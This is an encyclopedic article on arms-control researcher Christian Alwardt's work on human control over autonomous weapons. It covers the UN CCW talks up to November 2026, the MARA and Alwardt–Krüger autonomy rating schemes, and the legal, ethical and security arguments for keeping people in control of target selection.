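# Christian Alwardt on human control over autonomous weapons

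## Christian Alwardt and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Christian Alwardt is a physicist and arms-control researcher who has worked at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg (IFSH). In papers published between 2015 and 2021, he argued that people should keep control over selecting and attacking targets. He wants states to ban some uses of autonomous weapons but accepts that they could allow others. He also doubts that the phrase "meaningful human control" is a sufficient basis for a treaty. The phrase refers to the demand that a person have enough understanding, information and time to decide on an attack and take responsibility for it, but governments disagree about what that requires.

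The member states of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have been disagreeing about autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they gave their experts two more years to draft a text, and left open whether it will be binding.

### Career and writings

Alwardt trained as a natural scientist before he worked on weapons. An older profile, Universität Hamburg's *Dr. Christian Alwardt*, lists a diploma thesis on atom trap trace analysis of krypton isotopes (a method for counting very rare atoms), then a co-authored study for the German parliament's technology assessment office and a first post at IFSH. According to a biography from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited centre in Kalkar, Germany, he also studied business administration and international relations and took a doctorate in natural sciences. Since 2008 he has carried out technology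 assessments, which are studies meant to work out what a technology will be able to do, and with what consequences, early enough to act on the findings. He has also served on expert committees and advised ministries.

That biography dates from February 2022. Alwardt was then a senior researcher and led a project, described in IFSH's *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence as Game Changers?*, that examined whether software transforms warfare and what that would mean for arms control. He may have left since, as IFSH's *The people at the institute* did not include him among its arms-control researchers in April 2026. Others at the institute still work on the subject. IFSH's *Arms Control and Emerging Technologies* lists a 2026 article on public opinion about autonomous weapons in four countries, co-written by IFSH researcher Anja Dahlmann.

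Alwardt wrote two of the relevant texts alone: the chapter *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre in 2021, and a 2019 German chapter that it builds on. With M. Krüger he wrote a short paper in 2016 on rating the autonomy of weapons. *Dr. Seltsam, oder wie ich lernte, die Drohne zu lieben*, by Weber, Rinke and Alwardt, surveys the debates about drones. *Internationale Rüstungskontrollbemühungen zu autonomen Waffensystemen* (Alwardt and Polle, 2018) examines why arms control for these weapons was moving so slowly. Alwardt's view of human control is known from papers like these rather than from interviews or hearings, so on several points it is a view he shares with a co-author.

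### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The debate concerns two "critical functions" of a weapon, selecting a target and attacking it. Three existing weapons divide these functions between people and machines in different ways.

- **A remotely piloted drone**, such as the American Reaper. It is an unmanned weapon system, meaning that nobody is on board, but a crew on the ground chooses the target and fires the missile. The drone may fly parts of its route by itself without being an autonomous weapon.
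- **A ship's missile-defence gun in automatic mode**, such as the American Phalanx. The crew switches the mode on. From then on the radar finds an approaching missile, a computer judges from its speed and course whether it threatens the ship, and the gun fires. Nobody approves the single burst, because there are only seconds to spare.
- **A loitering munition that homes on radar**, such as the Israeli Harpy. The crew sends it to an area, where it circles until it picks up a radar signal of the kind it is programmed to look for, and dives into the source. The crew knows the area and the type of target. It may not know which radar the munition will hit, or when.

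A common shorthand sorts such cases by the person's role. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person has decided on that attack, as with the drone. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with the ship's gun. With a human *out* of the loop, nobody can step in after activation, which is roughly the case when a crew launches a radar-homing munition it cannot call back. The labels describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself, since the same gun can also run in a mode where an operator approves each firing. They are also rough, since a sailor with two seconds to stop a gun counts as on the loop but could probably find out very little in that time.

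In 2012 the US Department of Defense defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The gun and the radar-homing munition both meet this definition. Alwardt and Polle quote it, but they write that no fully autonomous weapon, as the term is generally understood, existed in 2018. They say that only some functions of missile defence systems and loitering munitions are automated. These statements are compatible only if "fully autonomous" means much more than the definition requires, perhaps that a machine can handle many kinds of target in changing surroundings. Governments can therefore condemn fully autonomous weapons in Geneva without giving up any weapons they own.

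iPRAW, the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of researchers, took up the same difficulty in a 2019 statement to the Geneva delegates. It asked them to imagine two weapons that both select and engage targets without a person, one of which intercepts incoming munitions while the other does something more. A definition of autonomy puts the two together. The panel preferred to start from the human control that each requires.

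UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS). The online course *autonomy in weapons systems* calls that term problematic, and "lethal" is indeed an odd condition, because a munition that destroys an empty radar station has selected and attacked a target even if nobody dies.

### The Geneva talks from 2014 to 2019

The CCW is a 1980 framework agreement. States add protocols to it that prohibit or restrict particular weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The latest protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

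Campaigners brought autonomous weapons onto this agenda. A group of concerned scientists prompted Human Rights Watch to begin assembling the coalition now known as Stop Killer Robots. In 2013, the CCW's members agreed to discuss whether such weapons are compatible with international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, which includes the duties to spare civilians and avoid excessive harm. Experts met informally three times between 2014 and 2016, and Alwardt and Polle report that about three-quarters of the member states sent delegations.

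In 2015 states appeared to agree in rejecting weapons that decide on force against people without human intervention. At later meetings such a clear statement no longer had general approval. In 2016 states agreed on a weaker position, that a state is legally and politically responsible for the lawful use of its weapons and that ideas about appropriate human involvement in decisions on lethal force are fundamental to further talks.

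They also set up a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). It is open to all CCW members, decides by consensus, and first met in November 2017. In April 2018 the delegates held their first long discussion of how people and machines should work together in using a weapon. That year they reached consensus only on a recommendation to extend the group's mandate.

In 2019 the GGE completed a list of eleven guiding principles, which the CCW's members then endorsed. They include the principles that humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that states should review whether new weapons are legal. The principles have no legal force and do not settle how much control a person must have over a given attack, the question governments had been arguing about.

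### Three camps and two phrases

Some states want a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Others, most prominently the United States and Russia, hold that existing law is enough and will consider voluntary guidelines at most. In 2017, Germany and France proposed a middle option, a political declaration that would commit states publicly but not legally.

Germany's middle position has become harder to maintain. Eckert (2026), in *Autonome Waffen*, reports that the German government considers the use of weapons without human action possible in principle and has been pressing internationally for more latitude. Marxsen (2026), in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, notes that the armed forces plan to field weapons with autonomous capabilities, and sees this as a reason for Germany to work hard for international rules.

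Autonomous weapons appeal to militaries because they can react without the delay of sending a radio signal to an operator and letting the operator decide. Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung's *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), a summary from the German parliament's technology assessment office, found that every technologically advanced country had more autonomy on its agenda. Alwardt and Polle add that these weapons can help protect a country's own troops and operate without a permanent data link. They are not very impressed by the speed or the independence, because a fast reaction need not be a good decision and operators cannot update the mission of a weapon that is out of contact.

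The camps also favour different terms. In 2014 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) spoke of "meaningful, appropriate and responsible human control" over the critical functions, and the word "meaningful" caught on. The United States prefers a phrase from its 2012 directive, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

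The American wording, "appropriate human judgement", can be satisfied before launch, while "meaningful human control" at least suggests that a human must stay involved afterwards. An officer who studies the area, the enemy and the munition before launching a radar-homing weapon has exercised judgment, but may not control what the weapon attacks half an hour later. Alwardt and Polle find neither phrase adequate as it stands. They report that critics called meaningful human control vague and its scope unclear, but that those who preferred "appropriate human judgement" offered no more precise definition of their own. Some experts had already warned in 2015 that such concepts could supplement a strict examination of the legal rules on choosing targets but could not replace it.

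### How the talks stood at the end of 2026

The GGE's last session under its old mandate ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and through the following night. By Saturday morning the delegates had a consensus text that is not legally binding but could open the way to treaty negotiations. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that the last hours had considerably diluted three years of work. Fersen (2026), in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, reports that the United States and Russia pushed for softer wording into the night, and that Washington wanted latitude above all in the passages on human judgment.

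The UN General Assembly needs only a majority to adopt a resolution. It adopted its first on autonomous weapons in December 2023, asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second resolution a year later led to consultations in New York in May 2025. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

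Such a resolution cannot compel the CCW to act, and "an instrument" need not be a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' count during the CCW's review conference in November is a better measure of support for binding rules: 98 states were in favour of negotiating them or open to it.

Before that conference, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries from several regions wanted a draft within one year. Neither proposal won the consensus it needed. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, the GGE is to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol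 or a voluntary framework. The United States had argued for voluntary norms. Russia had raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law covers autonomous weapons.

The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are fair, because the GGE now has the task of writing an instrument, but any government that dislikes the result can still keep it from becoming law.

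### Why the talks stalled: the diagnosis of 2018

Alwardt and Polle thought the main difficulty was judging and regulating a weapon that did not yet exist. They traced three obstacles to this: states had no agreed definition, understood the technology poorly, and paid too little attention to the effects on international security.

The starting point has held up worst. It was already doubtful in 2018, given the guns and munitions described above, and is untenable now that weapons with these functions are in use. In Ukraine, both armies have flown drones that complete an attack by themselves after jamming cuts the link to the pilot, usually against a target the pilot picked. The German company Helsing, which already supplies Germany's armed forces, offers autonomous drones and aircraft. In *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), the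 German parliament's research service sets out the legal requirements and deals separately with swarms and with weapons that lose their data link.

The problem of defining autonomy remains, though it is smaller. In 2018 some writers defined autonomy by what the machine can do, some by the environment it works in and some by the control people retain. Official usage added to the confusion. A 2012 British defence paper called both autonomous and highly automated aircraft "unmanned", and the US Army used a single abbreviation for robots and autonomous systems. Alwardt and Polle also noticed that governments were starting to avoid the term "autonomous weapon" in their strategy papers, possibly because the public dislikes "killer robots".

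The GGE's text of September 2026 contains a definition, which delegates weakened at the last moment. The open question now concerns human control, and Marxsen finds that the outlines of the required control still need to be made more precise. Alwardt and Polle proposed grouping weapons by their technical capabilities, intended surroundings and remaining human control if no sharp definition could be found. This idea comes partly from Alwardt's rating paper with Krüger.

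Their argument about technology holds up better, because much of it never depended on the weapons being hypothetical. Soldiers, officials and campaigners had widely differing expectations of what autonomous weapons would do, mostly without research behind them, and military secrecy made the claims hard to check. That secrecy remains, as does the problem of deciding where a rule should apply. An autonomous weapon's capabilities come from sensors, software, communications and other parts working together, and Alwardt and Polle saw no clear way to measure how much each part contributes.

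Much of the software has both civilian and military uses, and it is easier to copy than hardware. An update could make a partly autonomous weapon autonomous with no visible change, and only inspecting the source code would prove the change. Traditional arms control defines a category of weapon, such as the battle tank, and limits how many are allowed. That method does not work for drones that differ only in their software, which is as true today as it was in 2018.

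The third obstacle was the CCW's mandate, which is to examine whether weapons comply with humanitarian law. Arms races and the danger that fast weapons escalate a crisis therefore came up only marginally in Geneva, and no other forum was responsible for addressing them. Alwardt and Polle suspected that some states were content with this because they wanted to remain free to pursue the technology's military and economic advantages. At the April 2018 session the United States presented the "humanitarian benefits" of the new technologies. Most warnings about arms races came from campaigners, who often used emotional images of killer robots. The two researchers wanted sober scenarios instead.

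On this point, the diagnosis still largely holds. The dispute at the 2026 review conference was again about whether existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The General Assembly's 2023 resolution widened the discussion somewhat by naming security among the concerns on which governments should comment, but collecting views falls far short of the dedicated forum that Alwardt and Polle found missing.

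Alwardt and Polle give less weight to the power of individual states to block a treaty, which the events of 2026 make hard to overlook. Their three obstacles are all failures of knowledge or attention, which research and better-designed talks could help to remove. Yet by November 2026 the delegates had a common text that included a definition, real weapons to look at and a large majority for going further, and the United States and Russia could still block a treaty mandate. Alwardt and Polle do mention blockades by states pursuing their own interests, but they leave the analysis of those interests to others and concede that better evidence would probably not lift the blockades directly. They hoped that sound security arguments might gradually persuade more states, inside the CCW and outside it.

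## Two schemes for rating a weapon's autonomy and human control

Alwardt helped develop two schemes for rating weapons before his 2018 paper with Polle. In December 2015 he and four colleagues published a formula that combines fourteen characteristics of a weapon into one risk score. Two months later he and Martin Krüger, a lieutenant colonel at IFSH, published a simpler scheme with three scales. Both schemes treat human control as a matter of degree and as only one of the factors that determine how worrying a weapon is. Greater intelligence raises a weapon's risk score in the formula but can make the weapon less of a problem in the scheme with Krüger.

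### Three scales: the paper with Krüger

Control comes in degrees because a crew can hand its tasks to a weapon one at a time. Alwardt and Krüger (2016), in *Autonomy of Weapon Systems*, take four kinds of task from research on automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A weapon may find and track a target by itself while a person still decides whether to fire. Alwardt and Krüger doubt that anyone can draw a sharp line between automation and full autonomy.

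They also thought that the amount of human control was not enough to define autonomy, because a machine that copes with new situations and one that only follows preset instructions can both run without human intervention. They took a second criterion, the predictability of the surroundings, from a 2013 UN report by Christof Heyns. He contrasted household appliances, which work in predictable surroundings, with autonomous systems, which can function in open and changing ones. In their basic version, a machine that needs no human input is "automatic" in predictable surroundings and "autonomous" in unpredictable ones. They kept human supervision as a separate grade of control, although many other authors treat it as no control at all.

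The fuller version adds the machine's own abilities, which gives three scales:

- **System intelligence, from 1 to 7.** A weapon at 1 has very simple sensing, such as a switch that is either on or off. At 4 it can assess simple changing situations, and at 7 it can assess all complex ones as a human operator would, having taught itself.
- **Loss of human control, from 1 to 4.** At 1 a person has total control, either by steering the weapon or by fixing its actions in advance. Control is partial at 2. At 3 a person supervises and can override or abort, and at 4 nobody controls when the weapon acts or what it does.
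- **Complexity of the surroundings, from 1 to 4.** The steps are a fixed position on a battlefield, movement on a battlefield, a contested environment and a civilian environment.

Alwardt and Krüger placed four weapons on these scales, using estimated values.

| Weapon | System intelligence | Loss of human control | Complexity of surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper drone | 4 | 2 | 2, 3 or 4 |
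| Anti-personnel mine | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Phalanx gun | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Cruise missile | 3 | 1 | 2, 3 or 4 |

The drone and the missile have several possible values for their surroundings, which vary by mission. Surprisingly, the missile scores better on human control than the drone, even though the drone has a crew. Nobody needs to steer a cruise missile, but people fix its actions before launch, which counts as total control on the scale. The missile would keep its score of 1 even if civilians had moved into the target building after it was programmed.

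The scales are meant to help identify combinations of scores that may conflict with norms and laws. The paper's example is a simple system acting on its own in a complex civilian environment, which would score low for intelligence and 4 on each of the other scales. Alwardt and Krüger drew the region containing such combinations only as a hypothetical shape. The combination matters more than any one score, since a simple machine may be acceptable if a person makes the decisions or if there are no civilians nearby.

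The mine has low intelligence and no human control, but its score of 1 for surroundings keeps it out of that corner. That score assumes the minefield stays part of a battlefield. If villagers come back to farm the land, the score should rise to 4, which puts the mine in the worst position on all three scales even though the mine itself hasn't changed. The scheme can handle this if someone updates the score.

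Alwardt and Krüger write that some uses may require a certain degree of system intelligence, but they do not say whether enough intelligence could ever replace human control. It is therefore less clear what follows for a very intelligent weapon that acts alone among civilians.

### Fourteen scores: the MARA formula

In *First Steps towards a Multidimensional Autonomy Risk Assessment (MARA) in Weapons Systems* (2015), Dickow, Dahlmann, Alwardt, Frank Sauer and Niklas Schörnig set out to help politicians decide when a weapon is too autonomous and too powerful to field. The German Foreign Office helped pay for the work. The team used "risk" mainly to mean a lack of human control combined with military potential, because the two together could harm international security.

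The team scored each weapon on fourteen characteristics, normally from 1 to 10, in five groups:

- **Physical characteristics:** range, time in operation without maintenance, and speed.
- **Armament:** the range of the weapon it carries, the radius within which it kills, and the number of attacks before rearming.
- **Human relevance:** a single score for lost human control. A remote cockpit scores 1. A machine that does everything while a person can veto the attack scores 8, one whose mission a person can only abort as a whole scores 9, and one that nobody controls scores 10.
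- **Information processing:** the field its sensors cover, the number of sensor types, its ability to navigate, and its ability to tell targets apart and carry out abstract orders.
- **Exposure:** how open its communications are to hacking, judged by their range, direction and encryption.

The formula adds all fourteen scores and then adds three of them again, those for human control, navigation and targeting:

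MARA = sum of the 14 scores + n × (control + navigation + targeting)

The team set the weighting factor n to 1, so the maximum is 140 + 30 = 170 points. The Reaper scores 17, 13, 2, 14 and 19 in the five groups, a subtotal of 65. It scores 2, 3 and 2 for control, navigation and targeting, which adds 7. The total is 72 points, or 42.4% of the maximum.

| Weapon | Lost human control (1–10) | Total points | Share of 170 |
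|---|---|---|---|
| UCLASS, a projected carrier-based combat drone | 8 | 107 | 62.9% |
| Swarm of 50 robot insects (hypothetical) | 9 | 101 | 59.4% |
| Single robot insect (hypothetical) | 9 | 90 | 52.9% |
| Eurofighter, a piloted aircraft | 1 | 83 | 48.8% |
| Swarm of 10 armed boats | 8 | 81 | 47.6% |
| Harpy loitering munition | 9 | 80 | 47.1% |
| Reaper drone | 2 | 72 | 42.4% |
| Guardium ground vehicle | 3 | 70 | 41.2% |
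| Single armed boat | 4 | 66 | 38.8% |
| Phalanx gun | 9 | 61 | 35.9% |
| Anti-personnel mine | 10 | 42 | 24.7% |

Dickow and colleagues suggested that any weapon scoring 50% or more should be considered for regulation. They called this threshold arbitrary and left the real decision to politics. Only the projected drone and the two robot-insect entries exceed it. None of these was in service, which matched the common view that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist yet. The team took this as a sign that the threshold was plausible.

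This is a weak argument. The Harpy and the Phalanx both fall below the threshold, although they meet the American definition. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, warn against definitions designed to cover only weapons that do not yet exist, and the same objection applies to a threshold that is attractive because it excludes every weapon already in service.

### What the total can hide

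With no human control, the Reaper would score just over the threshold. Its control score would rise from 2 to 10, and because that score counts twice, its total would rise by 16 points to 88, or 51.8%, if every other score stayed the same. This calculation is this reference's own and does not appear in the MARA paper.

Dickow and colleagues expected that in practice a Eurofighter without constant human control would also score higher on navigation and targeting, and the same should hold for the Reaper. But the Reaper's exposure score could fall. If the uncontrolled drone had no radio link to attack, its scores for the range and direction of its communications would drop from 10 and 4 to 1 each. With the other scores unchanged, the total would be 76, or 44.7%, which is below the threshold again. The formula counts the crew's control link as a danger, so removing it can offset much of the penalty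 for losing human control.

The mine is a harder test, and the team included it partly to check the formula. It has the worst possible score for human control but still has the lowest total. Human control accounts for at most 20 of the 170 points, and the mine earns few others except for how long it stays active. It does not move, has one sensor and has no communications to hack. Dickow and colleagues replied that a low score does not make the mine harmless, and that international law bans it for good reasons. That is a fair defence of the score, but it also means that a threshold on the total will miss some weapons that governments have good reason to restrict.

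Raising n, which the team offered as a way to give autonomy more weight, would not solve this, because n multiplies navigation and targeting as well as control, and the mine scores only 1 on each of those. By the same arithmetic, n would have to exceed 7 for the mine to score higher than the remotely piloted Reaper, and no value of n would put it above the Phalanx.

MARA's deeper problem is that it treats ability as a source of risk. A weapon that attacks indiscriminately gets 1 point for targeting, while one that can classify camouflaged targets gets 7. This suits a concern with arms races, because capable weapons matter more to the military balance, but it is a poor guide to the danger for civilians, who are usually safer if a weapon can tell them from soldiers. Alwardt's paper with Krüger fits the concern for civilians better. It also includes the weapon's surroundings. MARA has no score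 for these, so it gives a Reaper 72 points whether it is over a remote base or a town. Alwardt's later four-factor test assesses scenarios of use instead.

All the scores are estimates, because armed forces keep many of the details secret. The team relied on public data, comparisons with similar weapons and discussions among experts. The maker of the Guardium, for example, advertised it as fully autonomous, but the team assumed that people still controlled its weapons and gave it a 3. The team said that eleven cases were too few for firm conclusions.

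The paper also contains some errors, though correcting them doesn't change the ranking. It gives half of the 170-point maximum as 90 instead of 85, and one table lists the mine at 27.71% instead of 24.7%. It also gives the mine zeros for exposure on scales that start at 1.

### Later ways of assessing the risk

More recent work avoids some of these problems, often by not combining scores into a single total. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, want to assess each autonomous function separately and list its known risks in a public database. They consider a robot's path planning generally uncontroversial, but the use of facial recognition to pick human targets deeply controversial. MARA, by contrast, counts better navigation and better targeting twice each. Conn and colleagues also cite the anti-personnel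 mine as an example of automation that can be ethically problematic without any artificial intelligence.

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, keep a numerical total but base it on human control alone. Their subject is state software that chooses its own targets and actions. They score it from 0 to 1 on how well the state understands it, can predict it, can override it, has time to intervene and can audit it afterwards. The weights are 0.25, 0.25, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10. The score a weapon needs depends on p, the probability that the target most likely to be civilian really is civilian:

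required score = 0.70 × p + 0.28

The 0.28 follows from their assumption that the expected military advantage must be at least fifteen times the harm, a ratio that no court has adopted. A weapon needs 0.875 if p is 0.85, and 0.98 if the target is certainly civilian, so the required value depends on the weapon's surroundings, which MARA leaves out. Eleven real cyber operations scored 0.66 at most. An invented defensive system scored 0.91, but only 0.80 to 0.82 in three runs of a language model using the same criteria. The weights are illustrative, so the precise figures deserve no more trust than MARA's.

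Nayak and colleagues offer a useful remedy for misleading totals, which is to check each aspect separately as well. They point out that a weapon with perfect scores on four aspects and only 0.60 for override would otherwise pass the 0.875 requirement with a total of 0.88. A similar rule for MARA could flag any weapon with a control score of 9 or 10. It would catch the mine, but also the Harpy and the Phalanx, which armed forces have long used. It would miss the projected carrier drone, because its operator keeps a veto. Governments would have to decide whether they object to any loss of control or only to loss of control in powerful new weapons.

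Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adapt a method from climate research. They consider the hazard a weapon poses, the people and things within its reach, how vulnerable these are, and what could limit the harm, such as a remote off switch. Assessors then combine the severity of a possible harm with its likelihood. In the example grid, a serious harm is a high risk if its likelihood is 20 to 40% and an extreme risk if it is 60 to 80%. A mine in a field that villagers cross could be rated as risky even if it is slow and simple.

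The method also adjusts for the strength of the evidence, so a low likelihood based on weak evidence can count as much as a higher one based on strong evidence. MARA makes no such adjustment, so it adds a guess about secret software to the total in the same way as a published top speed.

Blanchard and colleagues then ask how much risk the international community would accept. They suggest weighing the damage to a legal principle, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, against the importance of the military benefit. The legal theorist Robert Alexy devised a formula for this, but they decline to put numbers into it because states have not agreed on the risks and any figures could seem arbitrary. Dickow and colleagues accepted that objection to their own 50% figure but published it anyway, to give negotiators a specific number to debate.

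## The legal, ethical and security arguments for human control

Both rating schemes count lost human control as a problem, with little explanation of why it is one. Alwardt took up that question in the 2021 article *A necessary step back?*, written with Niklas Schörnig, who had also worked on the MARA formula. They think states should regulate autonomous weapons and perhaps ban them. But they found that campaigners relied too much on legal and ethical arguments, which had won over some governments but not the technologically advanced ones. Alwardt and Schörnig attribute these arguments to others and raise doubts about both kinds, and they base their own case on international security.

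### The legal argument

Humanitarian law sets three main rules for an attack. Attackers must distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and aim only at the military ones. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as checking the target beforehand and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

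Critics such as the roboticist Noel Sharkey doubted early on that a machine could follow these rules. A camera may pick out a rifle without showing whether its owner is a fighter, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender. Proportionality is harder still, because nobody can quantify it. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, notes that people can only assess it case by case. Precaution requires someone to notice that the situation has changed, and software trained on examples can behave unpredictably in new situations.

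Another roboticist, Ronald Arkin, replied that a machine would not have to be perfect. It might match or outdo people, since it feels no fear or anger and can hold its fire because it does not need to protect itself. The US delegation in Geneva took up this reasoning. Alwardt and Schörnig add that some uses carry little risk of breaking the law, such as an unmanned submarine that hunts enemy submarines. Even Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who opposes autonomous weapons, accepts that possibility.

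Both sides rely on assumptions about future technology, and Alwardt and Schörnig see a further difficulty for the critics. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to examine whether the use of a new weapon would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". If no autonomous weapon can comply with the law, all of them should fail this review, and it is unclear why states need a new ban. If a weapon passes, the legal objection to it is unfounded.

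This dilemma arises only if the reviews work. Each state reviews its own weapons, so the government that decides whether a weapon is lawful is also the one that wants it. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, point out that only a few states carry out such reviews and that none has to share the results. An update can also change how a weapon behaves after it has passed review.

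Passing a review also does not make a weapon lawful in every use. The phrase "some or all circumstances" in Article 36 allows for a weapon that is lawful against warships on the open sea but unlawful in a town. A treaty could specify such limits for everyone. States have also banned weapons by treaty since Article 36 took effect. They prohibited blinding lasers in 1995, and the ICRC (2026) cites that ban as evidence that early regulation works.

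The dilemma shows that the legal argument is a poor basis for banning every autonomous weapon. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer (2019) reached a similar conclusion for different reasons in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*. They warn that better technology could overcome the objection that these weapons cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, and that this objection implies machines may freely kill soldiers as long as civilians stay unharmed.

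### Dignity and responsibility

Christof Heyns, whose 2013 UN report Alwardt and Krüger used, asked whether letting machines decide whom to kill might be wrong in itself, even if they obeyed the law and saved lives overall. He thought this removed a moment of deliberation that might otherwise have been possible. Heyns (2017) called the result "death by algorithm". The philosopher Peter Asaro argued that without an intentional and meaningful decision to use violence, the deaths are "meaningless and arbitrary".

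Sauer extends the argument to soldiers, saying that they have dignity too and that an autonomous weapon treats them as data points. He cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners. The court objected that the state would be using the passengers as mere instruments. The comparison is imperfect because the passengers were innocent, whereas the law already allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers.

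A related objection is that there may be no one to hold responsible for an attack. A court-martial cannot try a machine, the commander could argue that he or she did not foresee the target, and the programmer could argue that he or she wrote the code years earlier for a different war. ICRAC, a network of researchers that campaigns for limits on military robots, describes in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* a statement from Berlin demanding that at least one person be responsible and legally accountable for every decision to use force. A state could make the commander liable, but it would then be punishing someone for an attack that he or she could neither predict nor stop.

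Alwardt and Schörnig call the question of dignity important but decline to settle it. Their doubt comes from a comparison with older weapons such as landmines and booby traps, which also kill without anyone deciding on the particular death. Critics have fiercely condemned these weapons, but rarely for violating the victim's dignity. This leaves open how much human involvement dignity requires.

Critics of landmines rarely mentioned dignity. This doesn't refute the dignity argument, because a consistent defender can say that mines violate dignity too, but it makes it harder to explain why a machine with a camera crosses a moral line that a mine with a pressure plate does not. Amanda Sharkey (2018) concludes that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several ways but are not unique in this, and that critics should not rely on dignity alone.

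Sauer values the argument partly because the public responds to it. In surveys by the campaign against killer robots, opposition to autonomous weapons rose from 56% in 2016 to 61% in 2018, mostly for moral rather than legal reasons. Alwardt and Schörnig were more interested in the governments of advanced military powers, which had not responded to the argument.

### Heller and his critics

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, developed Arkin's reply into a broader attack on the critics of autonomous weapons. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that these critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and never panics. Psychologists have shown that bias, emotion and exhaustion badly distort people's decisions, especially in danger. Heller therefore expects machines to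 obey humanitarian law better than soldiers ever have.

Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic replied that critics need no such ideal. In their view the law presupposes fallible people who understand what killing means, and a machine has no such understanding. They also attacked Heller's evidence. He had cited a company's claim of 94.78% accuracy in recognising objects, and a promotional video for a scanner that finds concealed weapons with almost 95% certainty. The scanner was built for places like shopping malls and hotels, which are very different from a battlefield full of camouflage and deception.

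Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, agrees that companies' claims deserve scepticism. Under his test, a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of combat only if it can show that the weapon obeys the law at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks weapons could pass this test soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a dense city. He argues that most of the law depends on things a sensor can detect, such as a uniform or raised hands, but grants that some cases need human judgment, such as two boys playing with toy guns. He also asks what the moral objection would be to using a machine that did kill fewer civilians.

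Schwarz and Renic are more convincing on the present evidence. But Heller's question is hard for anyone who objects on principle, because they must accept some additional civilian deaths to keep the decision under human control. His test also has a gap, because it is applied to one kind of combat at a time. A weapon could identify every target correctly and still help to start a war that neither side wanted, which is the sort of danger that Alwardt and Schörnig put first.

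### The security argument

Alwardt and Schörnig rank the security argument highest because it concerns every state, whatever that state thinks about law or dignity. It also doesn't depend on how autonomy is defined or on whether the weapon kills anyone.

They begin with speed, which makes these weapons attractive to armed forces. The radio link alone can delay a remote pilot's commands by up to several seconds, so a weapon that doesn't have to wait for commands has an advantage.

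This puts pressure on rivals to automate too. A rumour may be enough, because an observer who can count tanks still cannot see how good the software connecting them is. According to Altmann and Sauer, Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only where events move faster than human reactions, as in cyber warfare. But he conceded that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. If both sides think this way, each one's precautions give the other a reason to automate further, which leads to an arms race.

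In a crisis, the same speed leaves less time to discover a mistake. Altmann and Sauer imagine two hostile swarms of drones close together, each programmed to react within a split second. One swarm mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fires, and the other fires back. They compare this with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when high-speed trading programs helped cause a sudden collapse in US share prices. The exchange's circuit breakers suspended trading, but no authority can halt a battle between two states.

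People have sometimes prevented escalation. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a satellite warning of American missile launches and correctly judged it to be false, partly on a gut feeling and partly because he did not fully trust the system. Sauer doubts that a completely automated system could have made that decision.

The weapons would also spread, because their software is easy to copy. In 2017, Altmann and Sauer thought it was already feasible to convert a remotely controlled combat drone to fire when a simple program recognised a pattern. Alwardt and Schörnig worry that armed groups with no interest in obeying the law would be more willing than states to use such weapons. They also expect the spread of these weapons to threaten the countries that pioneered them.

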